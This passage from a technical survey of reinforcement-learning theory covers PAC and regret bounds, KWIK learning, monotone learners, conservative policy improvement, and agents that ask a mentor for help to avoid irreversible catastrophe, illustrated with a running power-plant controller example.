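For agents that act, theorists usually count errors per episode. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, study an agent that repeats the same task, much as a doctor treats a series of patients. Each episode has H steps and starts afresh, so a trap lasts only until the episode ends. In episode k, the expected total reward of the agent's policy falls short of the best possible by a gap Δ_k. The regret after T episodes is the sum of the first T gaps. Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, a PAC bound instead limits the number of episodes with a gap above ε, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

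Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where frequent mild side effects and rare severe complications can add up to the same regret. If each episode treats one patient, a regret of 1,000 after a million episodes could mean that every patient lost 0.001, or that 1,000 patients lost 1 and the rest lost nothing. Regret can also grow slowly while severe errors continue forever. If an agent errs on the same schedule as Leike's lever-puller, losing 1 only in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its regret after a million episodes is 20.

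A PAC bound would rule out that agent, but it doesn't count errors smaller than its tolerance, ε. If ε is 0.01, an agent that loses 0.005 in every episode counts as making no errors, even though it never improves and loses 5,000 over a million episodes. Many PAC algorithms behave like this by design, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best.

An algorithm is Uniform-PAC if its error counts stay below their caps at every tolerance at once. With N_ε for the number of episodes whose gap exceeds ε, the definition is

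P(for some ε > 0, N_ε > F(1/ε, log(1/δ))) ≤ δ,

where F is a polynomial that also depends on H and on the numbers of states and actions. Suppose F works out at 100/ε². Then, outside the failure probability δ, at most 400 episodes have a gap above 0.5 and at most 10,000 have a gap above 0.1. The gaps must converge to zero, since only finitely many exceed any given ε. Regret is under control as well. The kth largest gap can be at most 10/√k, and over a million episodes these add up to less than 20,000.

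Most earlier algorithms fail this test. Those with good regret bounds typically attach an error bar to each action and choose the action with the best plausible outcome. The bars widen slowly with each episode, so a neglected action eventually looks promising again, and the algorithm tries every action infinitely often. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, uses bars whose width depends only on how often the agent has tried that action in that situation, so it can permanently reject a bad action.

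This has a drawback that no algorithm can avoid. Dann and colleagues prove that an agent cannot have both a finite PAC bound at small tolerances and sublinear expected regret, even when it only chooses between two levers with random payoffs. If it stops trying the second lever after finitely many attempts, there is some chance that it has given up on the better one and will lose reward in every later episode. Uniform-PAC includes that chance in its failure probability δ.

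The caps can also be too large to be useful. The smallest system in Dann and colleagues' experiments has 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps per episode. For a tolerance of 1, which is a tenth of the maximum reward, the main term of UBEV's cap is 750,000 episodes, not counting an unspecified constant and logarithmic factors. The permitted bad episodes may also come at any time. A patient's death in one of them counts as one error, because the next episode begins with a new patient.

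*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys later work. For small finite systems with S states and A actions, the number of episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best is now known to be proportional to SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For the small system above, that is 15,000 before constants. Other researchers have extended Uniform-PAC to systems too large to list state by state, but their theorems assume Bellman completeness, which means roughly that a step of planning never leads outside the family of functions the agent uses. Steier writes that this assumption can rarely be checked in practice, and lists as an open problem finding Uniform-PAC bounds under conditions that can be verified from data. Policy certificates, which bound the loss of the current policy before each episode, are of more direct use to a plant's owners. Steier recommends deploying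 a policy only once its certificate is below the tolerance.

### Optimistic agents

Mistake bounds also exist for agents that are never reset. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) describe an agent for any finite class of deterministic environments. The agent picks the environment in which it could earn the most reward, follows the best policy for it, and switches only when a percept contradicts that environment. From some step on, the agent is exactly optimal given the history it has reached.

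They also cap the number of steps at which its value falls short by more than ε. If values lie between 0 and 1, the cap for a class of M environments is

M · ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the bound is just under 300 steps for each environment, because the next 300 steps carry about 95% of the discounted weight. If no contradiction comes in that time, the agent gets nearly all the value it predicted, which is at least as much as the true environment can give. So it can fall short of the optimal value by more than ε only in the 300 steps before a contradiction, and each contradiction removes at least one environment.

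For 2^20 environments the cap is 314 million steps, and it is below the controller's million steps only for classes of up to 3,338 environments. The cap grows in proportion to the number of environments, M, while the halving bound grows with log M. The difference arises because an agent sees only the results of its own actions. If one of 2^20 codes opens a safe, each failed attempt rules out only one code, whatever learning method the agent uses.

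A low error count doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose the class contains only the real plant, which yields a reward of 0.9 a minute, and the imaginary one, in which a release raises the reward to 1 forever. The optimistic agent prefers the imaginary plant, so it opens the vent in the first minute. The benchmark and the agent's own value then both drop to 0, so the agent makes only one error in total.

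When environments involve chance, Sunehag and Hutter's agent drops any candidate environment that makes its history much less probable than the best-fitting candidate does. They prove that, with a probability the designer can set close to 1, the agent's value eventually comes within any given ε of the optimum. But the theorem doesn't bound the number of errors, so it doesn't limit what the agent does in any finite initial stretch.

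### Answering "I don't know"

In the last minute of the plant's run, the halving algorithm's hypotheses were almost evenly split, and it guessed anyway. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposes a framework, KWIK, in which the learner must not guess. At each step it either makes a prediction accurate to within ε or answers "I don't know" and then observes the outcome, possibly with noise. A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. A KWIK bound limits the number of times the learner answers "I don't know", rather than the number of mistakes.

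For a finite class without noise, the enumeration algorithm keeps the same list of functions as the halving algorithm. It predicts only if every function on the list agrees, and otherwise says "I don't know". Each time it says this, the outcome it then sees rules out at least one function, so it says it at most |H| − 1 times for a class of size |H|. In the example of the jump in load, this learner forecasts correctly for 999,999 minutes and says "I don't know" in the last one. It signals the jump when that minute arrives, although the theorem gives no way to know the minute in advance.

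If the load rises by one level a minute and the grid holds, each new load rules out only the hypothesis that the grid fails at exactly that level. The enumeration algorithm may then answer "I don't know" 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 times, whereas halving makes at most 20 mistakes. The controller would give this answer every minute for its entire service life.

The cap is lower for other classes. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one particular patron is present, unless another particular patron is there to prevent it. With 20 patrons there are 20 × 19 = 380 hypotheses, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 379 times, although there are about a million possible groups of guests. The halving algorithm would make at most 8 mistakes. When outcomes are random, the caps also depend on the accuracy required. To learn a fixed probability to within 0.01, with a 1% chance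 of failure, Li and colleagues' method observes 26,492 outcomes before it makes its first prediction.

Allowing even one mistake drastically reduces how often the grid learner must say "I don't know". Suppose it has D "I don't know" answers left and is allowed one mistake. If at most D + 1 hypotheses disagree with the majority, it can follow the majority, because a mistake would leave at most D + 1 hypotheses, which it could sort out by enumeration. If more disagree, it says "I don't know", and learning the correct answer removes at least D + 2 hypotheses. For 2^20 hypotheses, an initial D of 1,446 is enough. Allowing the mistake is very worthwhile if all mistakes are about equally harmful, but useless if the one mistake opens the vent.

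The ban on mistakes also depends on the class containing the true threshold. If it doesn't, all the remaining hypotheses can agree and be wrong. Li and colleagues require the cap on "I don't know" answers to hold even then, but they don't require the predictions to be accurate.

KWIK also doesn't specify what a controller should do in a minute when its forecaster outputs "I don't know". Li and colleagues developed the framework for efficient exploration, where agents usually respond to the unknown with optimism. In their example, an agent looking for the cheapest route provisionally assumes that a road of unknown cost is free, which encourages it to try that road. A plant controller built the same way would open the vent. If it kept the vent shut in those minutes instead, it would never open it by mistake, provided the class is right, but it could miss over a million power cuts in the worst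 case. It could also ask a person, but with the slowly rising load that person would have to answer once a minute for almost two years.

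## Learners that never get worse

A mistake bound can hold for a controller that works perfectly for 999,999 minutes and then opens the vent by mistake. Owners who have tested a controller and found it good enough may want a different promise, that it will not get worse. A monotone learner's expected error never rises as it receives more data. Several standard methods are not monotone, though many people assume that all sensible learners are. It took 25 years to settle whether a monotone learner could also be universally consistent, meaning that its error approaches the lowest possible under every distribution.

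### When more data does harm

Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, define several degrees of monotonicity. Let A(S_n) be the model that learner A produces from n independent examples, and let R be the model's expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. The learner is locally monotone at n, for that distribution, if

E[R(A(S_{n+1}))] ≤ E[R(A(S_n))],

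where each average runs over all samples of the given size. It is weakly monotone if there is some N such that this holds for every n ≥ N and every distribution on the given domain. It is globally monotone if N = 1 will do.

One of their examples fits a line through the origin, y = hx, by least squares. The data contain only two possible points. The common point has x = 1/10 and y = 1. The rare point has x = 1 and y = 1, and its probability is one in 100,000. If a sample contains only common points, the fitted slope h is 10 and the line passes exactly through the common point. If the rare point turns up once among n examples, it drags the slope down, and the squared error on the common point becomes

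0.81/(1 + 0.01(n − 1))².

This error shrinks as the sample gains common points, which pull the slope back up, but the chance that the sample contains the rare point grows in proportion to n. Up to n = 99 the second effect is larger, and the expected squared error rises from about 0.00082 to 0.00101, an increase of 24%. If the common point has x = 1/1000 instead and the rare point is rare enough, the expected error rises for about a million examples, which is the plant controller's whole lifetime.

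Using constructions of this kind, Loog and colleagues prove that linear models without a constant term are not weakly monotone for any N, whether they minimise squared, absolute or hinge loss (the loss used in support vector machines). In their experiments, neither adding a constant term nor penalising large coefficients, a standard form of regularisation, fixed the problem.

A learner can also start with the right answer, so that any change makes it worse. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) describes a Bayesian learner that estimates the probability of heads for a fair coin. Before any toss it gives heads a probability of 1/2, which is correct, and its expected logarithmic loss is 0.693, the lowest possible. After one toss it gives 2/3 to whichever side came up, and the loss rises to 0.752. If coins were drawn from the learner's prior, its loss averaged over all of them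 would never rise, but it can still rise for a particular coin, as it does here.

None of this contradicts PAC theory, because the error can rise while staying below a falling bound. A learner can also be monotone without any PAC bound. An example is the "memorize" algorithm, which returns the majority label for points it has seen and a default label for all others.

### The conjecture and its refutation

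In their 1996 textbook on pattern recognition, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi called a classification rule "smart" if its expected error never rises as the sample grows, whatever the distribution. They conjectured that no universally consistent rule is smart. The conjecture is plausible because a universally consistent learner has to consider more and more complicated classifiers as data come in, and each increase in complexity might temporarily raise its error.

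Pestov (2021), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, refuted the conjecture for problems with two labels. He started from rules that divide the points into cells and give each cell the most common label among its examples. Such a rule is monotone if the cells are fixed, but to be consistent it has to keep splitting them, and a split can raise the error.

Suppose, for instance, that 5% of the labels in a cell are 1 and that three examples vote. The expected error is 5.65%, close to the 5% error of always predicting 0. If we then split the cell into equal halves and all the 1s lie in one half, they make up 10% of the labels there. With three examples voting in each half, the expected error is 12.24% in that half and zero in the other, or 6.12% on average, so the rule does worse with twice as many examples.

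The trouble arises in cells where nearly all labels agree. Pestov's rule therefore splits a cell only when a test on separate data shows that the share of 1s is between ε and 1 − ε, where ε shrinks as the data grow. It also keeps its old classifier until it has enough data to split safely.

Viering, Mey and Loog posed a related open problem at a 2019 conference, asking what makes a learner monotone when it only has to find the best classifier in a fixed class. In *Monotone Learning*, Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) answered both questions for any finite number of labels by giving a procedure that makes any classification learner monotone.

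### How to make any learner monotone

The procedure needs to keep error from rising only at selected sample sizes, because it can ignore new examples between them. At each selected size, it trains the original learner on a longer initial part of the data to produce a candidate classifier, then compares the candidate with the current classifier on examples it has set aside.

A learner that compares its current classifier with a candidate can pick the worse one. If the current classifier has an error of 10% and the candidate 11%, any chance of picking the candidate raises the expected error above 10%. The learner can avoid this risk by never switching, but then it never learns.

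Bousquet and colleagues get round this by making the output slightly worse on purpose and reducing the handicap as data accumulate. With two labels, the procedure flips each prediction with a small probability r, which turns an error of e into

e + r(1 − 2e).

For e = 10% and r = 1%, the error is 10.8%. At the next selected size, the procedure might lower r to 0.5%, which would reduce the same classifier's error to 10.4%. This reduction of 0.4 percentage points can offset the risk of a wrong switch. Even if the candidate is no better than a coin toss and the procedure picks it with probability 1%, the expected error is 0.99 × 10.4% + 0.01 × 50%, which is just under 10.8%.

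The trick would fail for a classifier that is wrong more than half the time, because random flips would improve it. So the procedure first compares each classifier with its opposite on some of the data and keeps the better one, which brings the expected error to 50% or less. With more than two labels, it compares all the versions made by shifting the labels in a cycle.

Making a learner monotone can reduce its efficiency, but only by a bounded amount. After m examples, the monotone learner's expected error is at most the original learner's error at some sample size between m/30 − 1 and m, plus a term of order √(log m/m). With a million examples, its error may be as high as the original learner's with about 33,000, plus 0.37 percentage points times an unstated constant. The bound has the same form for every distribution, so every PAC-learnable class has a monotone PAC learner. Pestov's rule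 has no such bound, and its waiting times can be very long.

### Experiments with cautious retraining

Viering, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, had tried a simpler approach without added noise. They focused mainly on individual runs, since in practice people usually gather data only once. Each round brings a batch of examples, and the program trains a new classifier on some of them and compares it with the best earlier one on the rest. One version switches whenever the new classifier makes no more errors than the old one. A more cautious version switches only if the new classifier is significantly better in a statistical test. Another uses cross-validation, which rotates the examples between training and testing.

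If each test wrongly approves a worse classifier with probability at most α, the cautious version gets through n rounds without getting worse with probability at least

(1 − α)^n.

At the α = 0.05 used in the main comparison, this guarantee is 13% over 40 rounds and 0.05% over 150. A 95% guarantee over 150 rounds needs an α of about 0.00034.

The results were far better than this guarantee. Viering and colleagues ran least-squares classifiers 100 times on each of three problems. Each run lasted 150 rounds on the two artificial problems and 40 on the third, a standard set of handwritten digits. On the "peaking" problem, the standard learner's error rises sharply when the number of examples is close to the number of input dimensions. On the "dipping" problem, its error is lowest with little data, then rises and never returns to that low. Each cell of the table gives the average error over a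 run, followed by the share of rounds in which the error rose.

| Method | Peaking | Dipping | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrain on all data | 0.198, 31% | 0.49, 50% | 0.42, 27% |
| Switch if no worse | 0.195, 23% | 0.45, 37% | 0.40, 12% |
| Switch if significantly better | 0.208, 0% | 0.38, 0% | 0.41, 0% |
| Cross-validation | 0.208, 34% | 0.28, 19% | 0.41, 28% |
| Tuned regularisation | 0.147, 43% | 0.49, 50% | 0.35, 45% |

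The zeros reported for the cautious version are rounded. It was somewhat slower than plain retraining on the peaking problem and much better on the dipping problem. Ordinary retraining with regularisation strength tuned on held-out data had by far the lowest average error on peaking and digits, and its error averaged over the 100 runs no longer rose with more data. Within single runs, however, its error rose in 43% and 45% of rounds, more often than any other method's. The cautious version's single runs almost never got worse, but its average curve was not entirely monotone on the artificial problems.

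Caution can also stop learning. Viering and colleagues saw the cautious version get stuck on one classifier when α and the comparison batches were small. Their test counts only examples on which the two classifiers disagree, and four wins out of four would happen by luck one time in 16, which is above the 5% threshold. The new classifier therefore needs at least five more wins than losses. In the digits experiment, each comparison used 20 examples, so the new classifier had to score at least 25 percentage points higher to replace the old one. Larger comparison batches in later rounds solve this problem but use more data. Viering and Loog report a later method by Zakaria Mhammedi that sets no data aside but requires an assumption about how complex the class of models is.

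### A falling bound and a falling error

Li, Zhang and Li (2025) claim in *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* that ordinary training by deterministic empirical risk minimization is monotone if the class of classifiers is finite or has finite VC dimension. But they prove only that a distribution of errors calculated from the PAC bound moves steadily towards the lowest achievable error as the sample grows, so the learner's actual error can still rise with more data.

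The expected error of empirical risk minimization can rise with more data, even when the class is finite and has VC dimension 1. If the class contains only the classifiers "always 0" and "always 1", empirical risk minimization is a majority vote. When ties go to 1 and 10% of labels are 1, the expected error is 18% after one example and 25.2% after two, because a single 1 among two examples creates a tie. The error falls to 12.2% after three examples, then rises to 14.2% after four.

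Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that rises in error are uncommon on easy problems. For rules such as "x₁ and not x₃", they trained 1,000 classifiers at each of 50 sample sizes, and the average error fell in 96% of the steps from one size to the next. The theoretical bound was much weaker at small sizes. With ten variables and 25 examples, it does not guarantee an error below 43.9%.

### What monotonicity adds to a test

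A learner can be monotone even if its expected error stays at 0.49 for 10^12 steps. The simple learner from the billion-point block example is a version of the memorize algorithm, so its expected error never rises, but it is still 49.95% after a million examples.

A monotone learner can remain monotone after its early behavior is replaced, as long as the replacement is bad enough. For example, a monotone learner from Bousquet and colleagues' procedure for two labels could be altered to toss a coin for every prediction until it has 10^12 examples. Coin tossing has an error of exactly 50% under every distribution, and the original learner's expected error is never above 50%, so the altered learner is also monotone.

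If a monotone learner's expected error is 1% after 1,000 examples, it is at most 1% at every larger sample size. Without monotonicity, no finite record of good forecasts could support that conclusion.

Monotonicity concerns the average error over all the training samples that could have turned up, though, so the owners would have to test more than one trained classifier. They could train 10,000 copies, each on its own 1,000 examples, and test each copy on one fresh example. The share of mistakes would almost certainly be within two percentage points of the expected error, and monotonicity guarantees that the expected error is no higher with larger training samples. The test takes 10,010,000 examples, and the guarantee no longer holds if the grid starts to behave differently.

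Even then, a single run can go badly. A learner could, after every example, output a perfect classifier with probability 99% and its exact opposite with probability 1%. Its expected error would always be 1%, so it would be monotone, but a controller that used it would act on the inverted classifier about once every 100 minutes. For a plant that runs once, the cautious wrapper's guarantee is more useful, because it applies to the classifiers that the controller actually uses. If the current classifier has an error of at most 1%, then with probability at least (1 − α)^n, the classifiers in the next n rounds all do too.

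### Improving a policy without losing ground

A new classifier faces the same distribution of examples as the old one, but a new policy leads the agent into different situations, so data from the old policy may be a poor guide to how the new one will do.

Sham Kakade and John Langford addressed this in 2002 with conservative policy iteration, which moves only a small way towards a proposed policy π′ at each update:

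π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′.

Their theorem is about environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Let A be the average advantage of π′, which is the value gained by letting π′ choose one action and then returning to π, averaged over the states that π visits. If A is positive and rewards lie between 0 and R, then choosing α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees that

value of π_new − value of π ≥ A²/(8R).

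With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and A = 0.1, α is 0.00025. The new policy follows π′ in one of every 4,000 decisions, and its value rises by at least 0.00125. In practice the agent has to estimate A, so the improvement holds only with high probability. Kakade and Langford also assume that the agent can restart from states drawn from a fixed distribution, which is easy in a simulator but impossible in a plant after a release.

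A policy can have a higher value than the one it replaces and still eventually ruin the plant. Suppose the old policy safely earns 0.9 a minute, and a new one earns 0.92 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each minute of causing a release. With γ = 0.99, the new policy's value is about 0.911, so it counts as an improvement. Over a million minutes it will almost certainly cause a release, typically within the first week.

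Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh proposed high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. Their method evaluates a new policy π on records of complete episodes from an old policy π_b whose action probabilities are known. It multiplies each episode's total reward by the weight

∏_t π(a_t | s_t)/π_b(a_t | s_t),

which corrects for how much more or less likely π was to take the recorded actions. The average of the weighted totals is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance, provided that the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one might take.

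The user chooses a minimum performance ρ and a failure probability δ. The algorithm picks a candidate policy using one part of the records and uses the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on its expected performance. It returns the candidate only if the bound is at least ρ, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. If the confidence bound is strict, the probability of returning a policy whose expected performance is below ρ is at most δ. If ρ is the old policy's performance, the agent can keep that policy until the evidence for a better one is strong enough. Thomas and colleagues also use approximate bounds, which need less data but don't strictly guarantee this limit on failure.

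The method needs much more data when episodes are long. If the new policy always takes an action that the old one takes 90% of the time, only 0.5% of 50-step episodes contain nothing but that action. Each of those gets a weight of 194 and all others get zero, so 1,000 recorded episodes include about five useful ones. The failure probabilities also add up over repeated updates, as they do for the cautious wrapper.

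Conservative bandits, which Yifan Wu, Roshan Shariff, Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2016, put a limit on losses during learning itself. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown average rewards. Here one of them is a default action with average reward μ₀, such as a company's current strategy. If μ(a_s) is the average reward of the action at step s, the agent must satisfy

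μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t for every t.

This requirement does restrict the first million steps, because it applies at each of them. Wu and colleagues' algorithm tries the most promising action only if the total would stay above the required level even on a pessimistic estimate, and otherwise takes the default. With high probability it meets the constraint at every step, and its regret after n steps with K alternatives is of order √(Kn) + K/(αμ₀), up to logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid either term, so a stricter baseline increases the regret.

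Suppose μ₀ = 0.9, α = 1%, and an untried action might earn nothing. The agent must then take the default action for 99 steps before it has accumulated enough reward to try anything else. If the plant controller followed this rule and the untried action was opening the vent, it could open the vent in minute 100, and its total reward would then exactly equal the required minimum. From minute 101 onwards, its total would stay below the minimum. The theorem does not cover this case, because in a bandit problem a bad action reduces the reward only in the step in which the agent takes it.

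## Asking a mentor where mistakes cannot be undone

A controller that follows the conservative rule may open the vent in minute 100, because it can learn what the vent does only by opening it. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the general difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It arises in Leike's two worlds with swapped rewards, where one first action leads to Heaven and the other to Hell. Most theorists avoid it by assuming that the environment is ergodic or resets regularly. Others let the agent ask a mentor, a trusted person or policy, to choose an action. The agent then sees what the mentor does in a situation and doesn't have to try the alternatives. With some further assumptions, this bounds the risk over the agent's whole run, including the first step.

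### Payoffs that are chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that makes T decisions. At step t it receives an input x_t, a list of n numbers that describes its situation. It then either chooses an action itself or queries the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) of an action y_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product

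μ_1(x_1, y_1) · μ_2(x_2, y_2) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T)

is therefore the probability of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, on the same inputs. If the mentor would survive with probability 99% and the agent's regret is 0.02, the agent survives with probability 97%.

This standard is much stricter than a small average loss. An agent with a payoff of 0.99999 at every step has an average loss of only 0.00001, but its chance of surviving a million steps is about 0.005%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not the regret per step, to tend to zero as T grows. They also want the number of queries to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent needs the mentor less and less often.

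The agent never observes payoffs, since in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some reason to apply an answer from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that there is a constant L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, mentor's action at x) − μ_t(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L · (distance from x to x′).

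Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one.

### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Local generalization does not solve the problem by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1, the highest possible value. In the worst case, then, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and every input in advance.

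The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, the lowest value local generalization permits. Because the two actions are equally good at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about the others, and the agent can only guess in sections where it has not asked.

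Suppose T = 1,000,000, L = 1 and f = 10,000, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections contain no query, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, each adding 1 in 40,000 to the risk on average, so its chance of surviving the run is about 1 in 77,000.

An agent that asked once in each section would be safe here and would need only 10,000 queries. But the worst case depends on how many questions the agent asks. There must be many more sections than queries, so that the agent has to guess in most of them, and many fewer sections than steps, so that errors do enough harm. With a million sections, the agent that asks 1,000 questions would survive with probability 88%. If queries grow more slowly than T, a suitable number of sections, f, always lies between the number of queries and T.

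### Mentors whose policy the agent can learn

The construction lets the mentor's policy follow any pattern across the sections. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with σ-smooth inputs, meaning that the probability of an input landing in any region is at most 1/σ times that region's share of the input space.

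Their algorithm for two actions keeps weights on a finite set of candidate policies that approximates the class. It works as follows:

- At random steps, the agent queries the mentor and lowers the weights of the candidates that disagree with the answer.
- At other steps, it draws a candidate at random according to the weights and considers the action that this candidate recommends.
- If the mentor has chosen that action at a nearby input, in answer to an earlier request for help, the agent takes it. If not, the agent asks for help.

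The weights limit how many errors the agent makes, and the check for a nearby answer limits what each error can cost. With n = 1 and T a million, the algorithm queries at random in 10% of steps and treats inputs within 0.0001 of each other as nearby. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 errors, each of which adds at most 0.0001 · L to the risk. In general, if d is the dimension of the class and D the largest distance between two inputs,

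expected regret ≤ C · (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

expected queries ≤ C · T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + D^n),

where C stands for unspecified constants and σ drops out in the Littlestone case. The first bound tends to zero, and so does the second when divided by T.

But convergence is slow if it takes many numbers to describe a situation. For a million steps, with d, L, σ and C all set to 1, the figures are:

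| Numbers per input (n) | Regret bound without log T | Regret bound with log T | Query bound without its last factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 7.2 | 720,000 |

A regret bound of 7.2 guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. For n = 10, the bound stays above 1 until T exceeds 10^41. With log T included, the query bound is above a million in every row, so an agent that asked at every step would satisfy it.

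The regret also falls as the planned length of the run, T, increases, not as the step t advances within a run. An agent's total risk cannot shrink as it acts, but an agent built for a longer run can be more cautious from the start and ask more questions. The designers therefore have to fix T in advance. Plaut and colleagues (2025) suggest the standard "doubling trick", where the agent starts again with a longer horizon whenever the old one runs out. This works for regret per step, but it cannot reduce the total risk to zero, because the agent has already taken the risks of the early periods.

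We can learn more about the agent's first steps from the algorithm's rules than from the bound. At step 1 the agent has no earlier answers, so it always asks the mentor. After that, it never takes an action by itself unless the mentor has taken the same action at a nearby input. If the plant controller used this algorithm, the vent would stay shut until the mentor had opened it.

For an all-or-nothing action, local generalization can rule out errors. Suppose opening the vent when the mentor would not is certain to cause a catastrophe, and the mentor's choice is always safe. Inputs where the mentor opens the vent must then be at least 1/L away from inputs where the mentor keeps it shut. If L = 100, that gap is 0.01, and a controller that copies the mentor only within a distance of 0.0001 never opens the vent by mistake. This guarantee holds from the first minute and doesn't depend on the unspecified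 constants.

But the gap may not exist. If a load meter has 2^20 levels on a scale from 0 to 1, and neighbouring levels can call for opposite actions, L is about a million. A distance of 0.0001 then covers about 100 levels, and the regret bound is useless. The assumption can't be dropped either, because if every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, however similar the situations, the agent has to avoid all mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove this is impossible even for finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.

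In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption with an example from X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description of the images would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't have to know this description, only how far the present case is from the nearest relevant case. Knowing that distance still requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and they acknowledge that building one is a major open problem.

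### Delegative reinforcement learning

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it leaves out how an action affects later situations. Vanessa Kosoy had already included these effects in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). MIRI's *New paper* (2019) explains that Kosoy's regret bound requires neither a trap-free world nor regular resets. Instead, the agent can delegate some of its actions to an advisor.

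The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), so the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent knows that the true environment is one of finitely many MDPs, each with finitely many states. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor, who then picks the action in its place.

In an earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the advisor knows the environment and the reward function, and the agent knows neither. Kosoy proved a regret bound of order T^(2/3), assuming the advisor is more likely to choose the optimal action than any other. In a toy case with only one state that isn't a trap, the agent delegates for about T^(2/3) steps, or 10,000 out of a million ignoring constant factors, and then repeats the advisor's most frequent action forever.

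*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* lets the agent observe rewards and assumes much less about the advisor. The advisor has to avoid catastrophic actions and take a nearly optimal action with positive probability. An action is catastrophic if it loses a share of the total value that does not vanish as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In the plant, a release in the first minute loses all the value that would have come after it, while a one-minute stoppage loses a share that tends to zero.

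According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. Its actions are therefore safe as long as the mentor never takes a catastrophic one. Because the mentor sometimes makes a nearly optimal choice, the agent eventually sees such a choice in each state it keeps visiting. It can then use its knowledge of the rewards to choose among the actions it has seen. If a mentor runs the plant at the best pressure one minute in ten, and at safe but wasteful pressures otherwise, the agent can learn to use the best pressure all the time.

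Regret is measured against the optimal policy from the start, not against the mentor. Plaut and colleagues report that the agent's average regret tends to zero as γ tends to 1, and that the bound grows in proportion to the number of states. *More precise regret bound for DRL* gives the bound explicitly, up to a constant factor, in terms of the number of candidate environments, their mixing time (roughly, how long they take to settle into long-run behavior), and the probability that the advisor acts optimally. If an advisor finds the best action in a state only once in 1,000 attempts, the advisor has to act in that state about 1,000 times, on average, before the agent sees that action.

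A commenter on one of Kosoy's forum posts objected that the proof assumes every state is reachable from the initial one, and so might cover only ergodic environments. But the assumption, as stated, excludes only states that the agent could never enter, so it still allows traps that the agent can reach from the initial state but cannot return from.

### Infinitely many states

With a finite number of states, an agent that runs long enough can ask about each of them, but a real agent probably never meets exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended their 2024 paper with the open problem of finding an agent whose regret and number of queries both grow more slowly than T in irreversible MDPs. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues solved it for mentors who satisfy local generalization and whose policy comes from a learnable class, as before. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities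 for the next state.

They start the mentor and the agent in the same state, let each act for T steps, and compare their total rewards. An agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven therefore pays for it at every later step. The regret bound is

C · L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ),

without the term 1/σ in the Littlestone case. The number of queries grows at the same power of T.

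The agent again follows a learned policy in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. It rarely departs from the mentor's action, and only where doing so hardly changes the probabilities for the next state. Suppose that, over a run of T steps, these departures together create a probability δ of ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this lowers the expected total reward by at most about δT. If δ tends to zero as T grows, so does the regret per step, so avoiding catastrophe in this strong sense is enough to earn almost as much reward as the mentor. The mentor need not be optimal, but the theorem only guarantees that the agent nearly matches the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the optimum.

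### Early and late disasters

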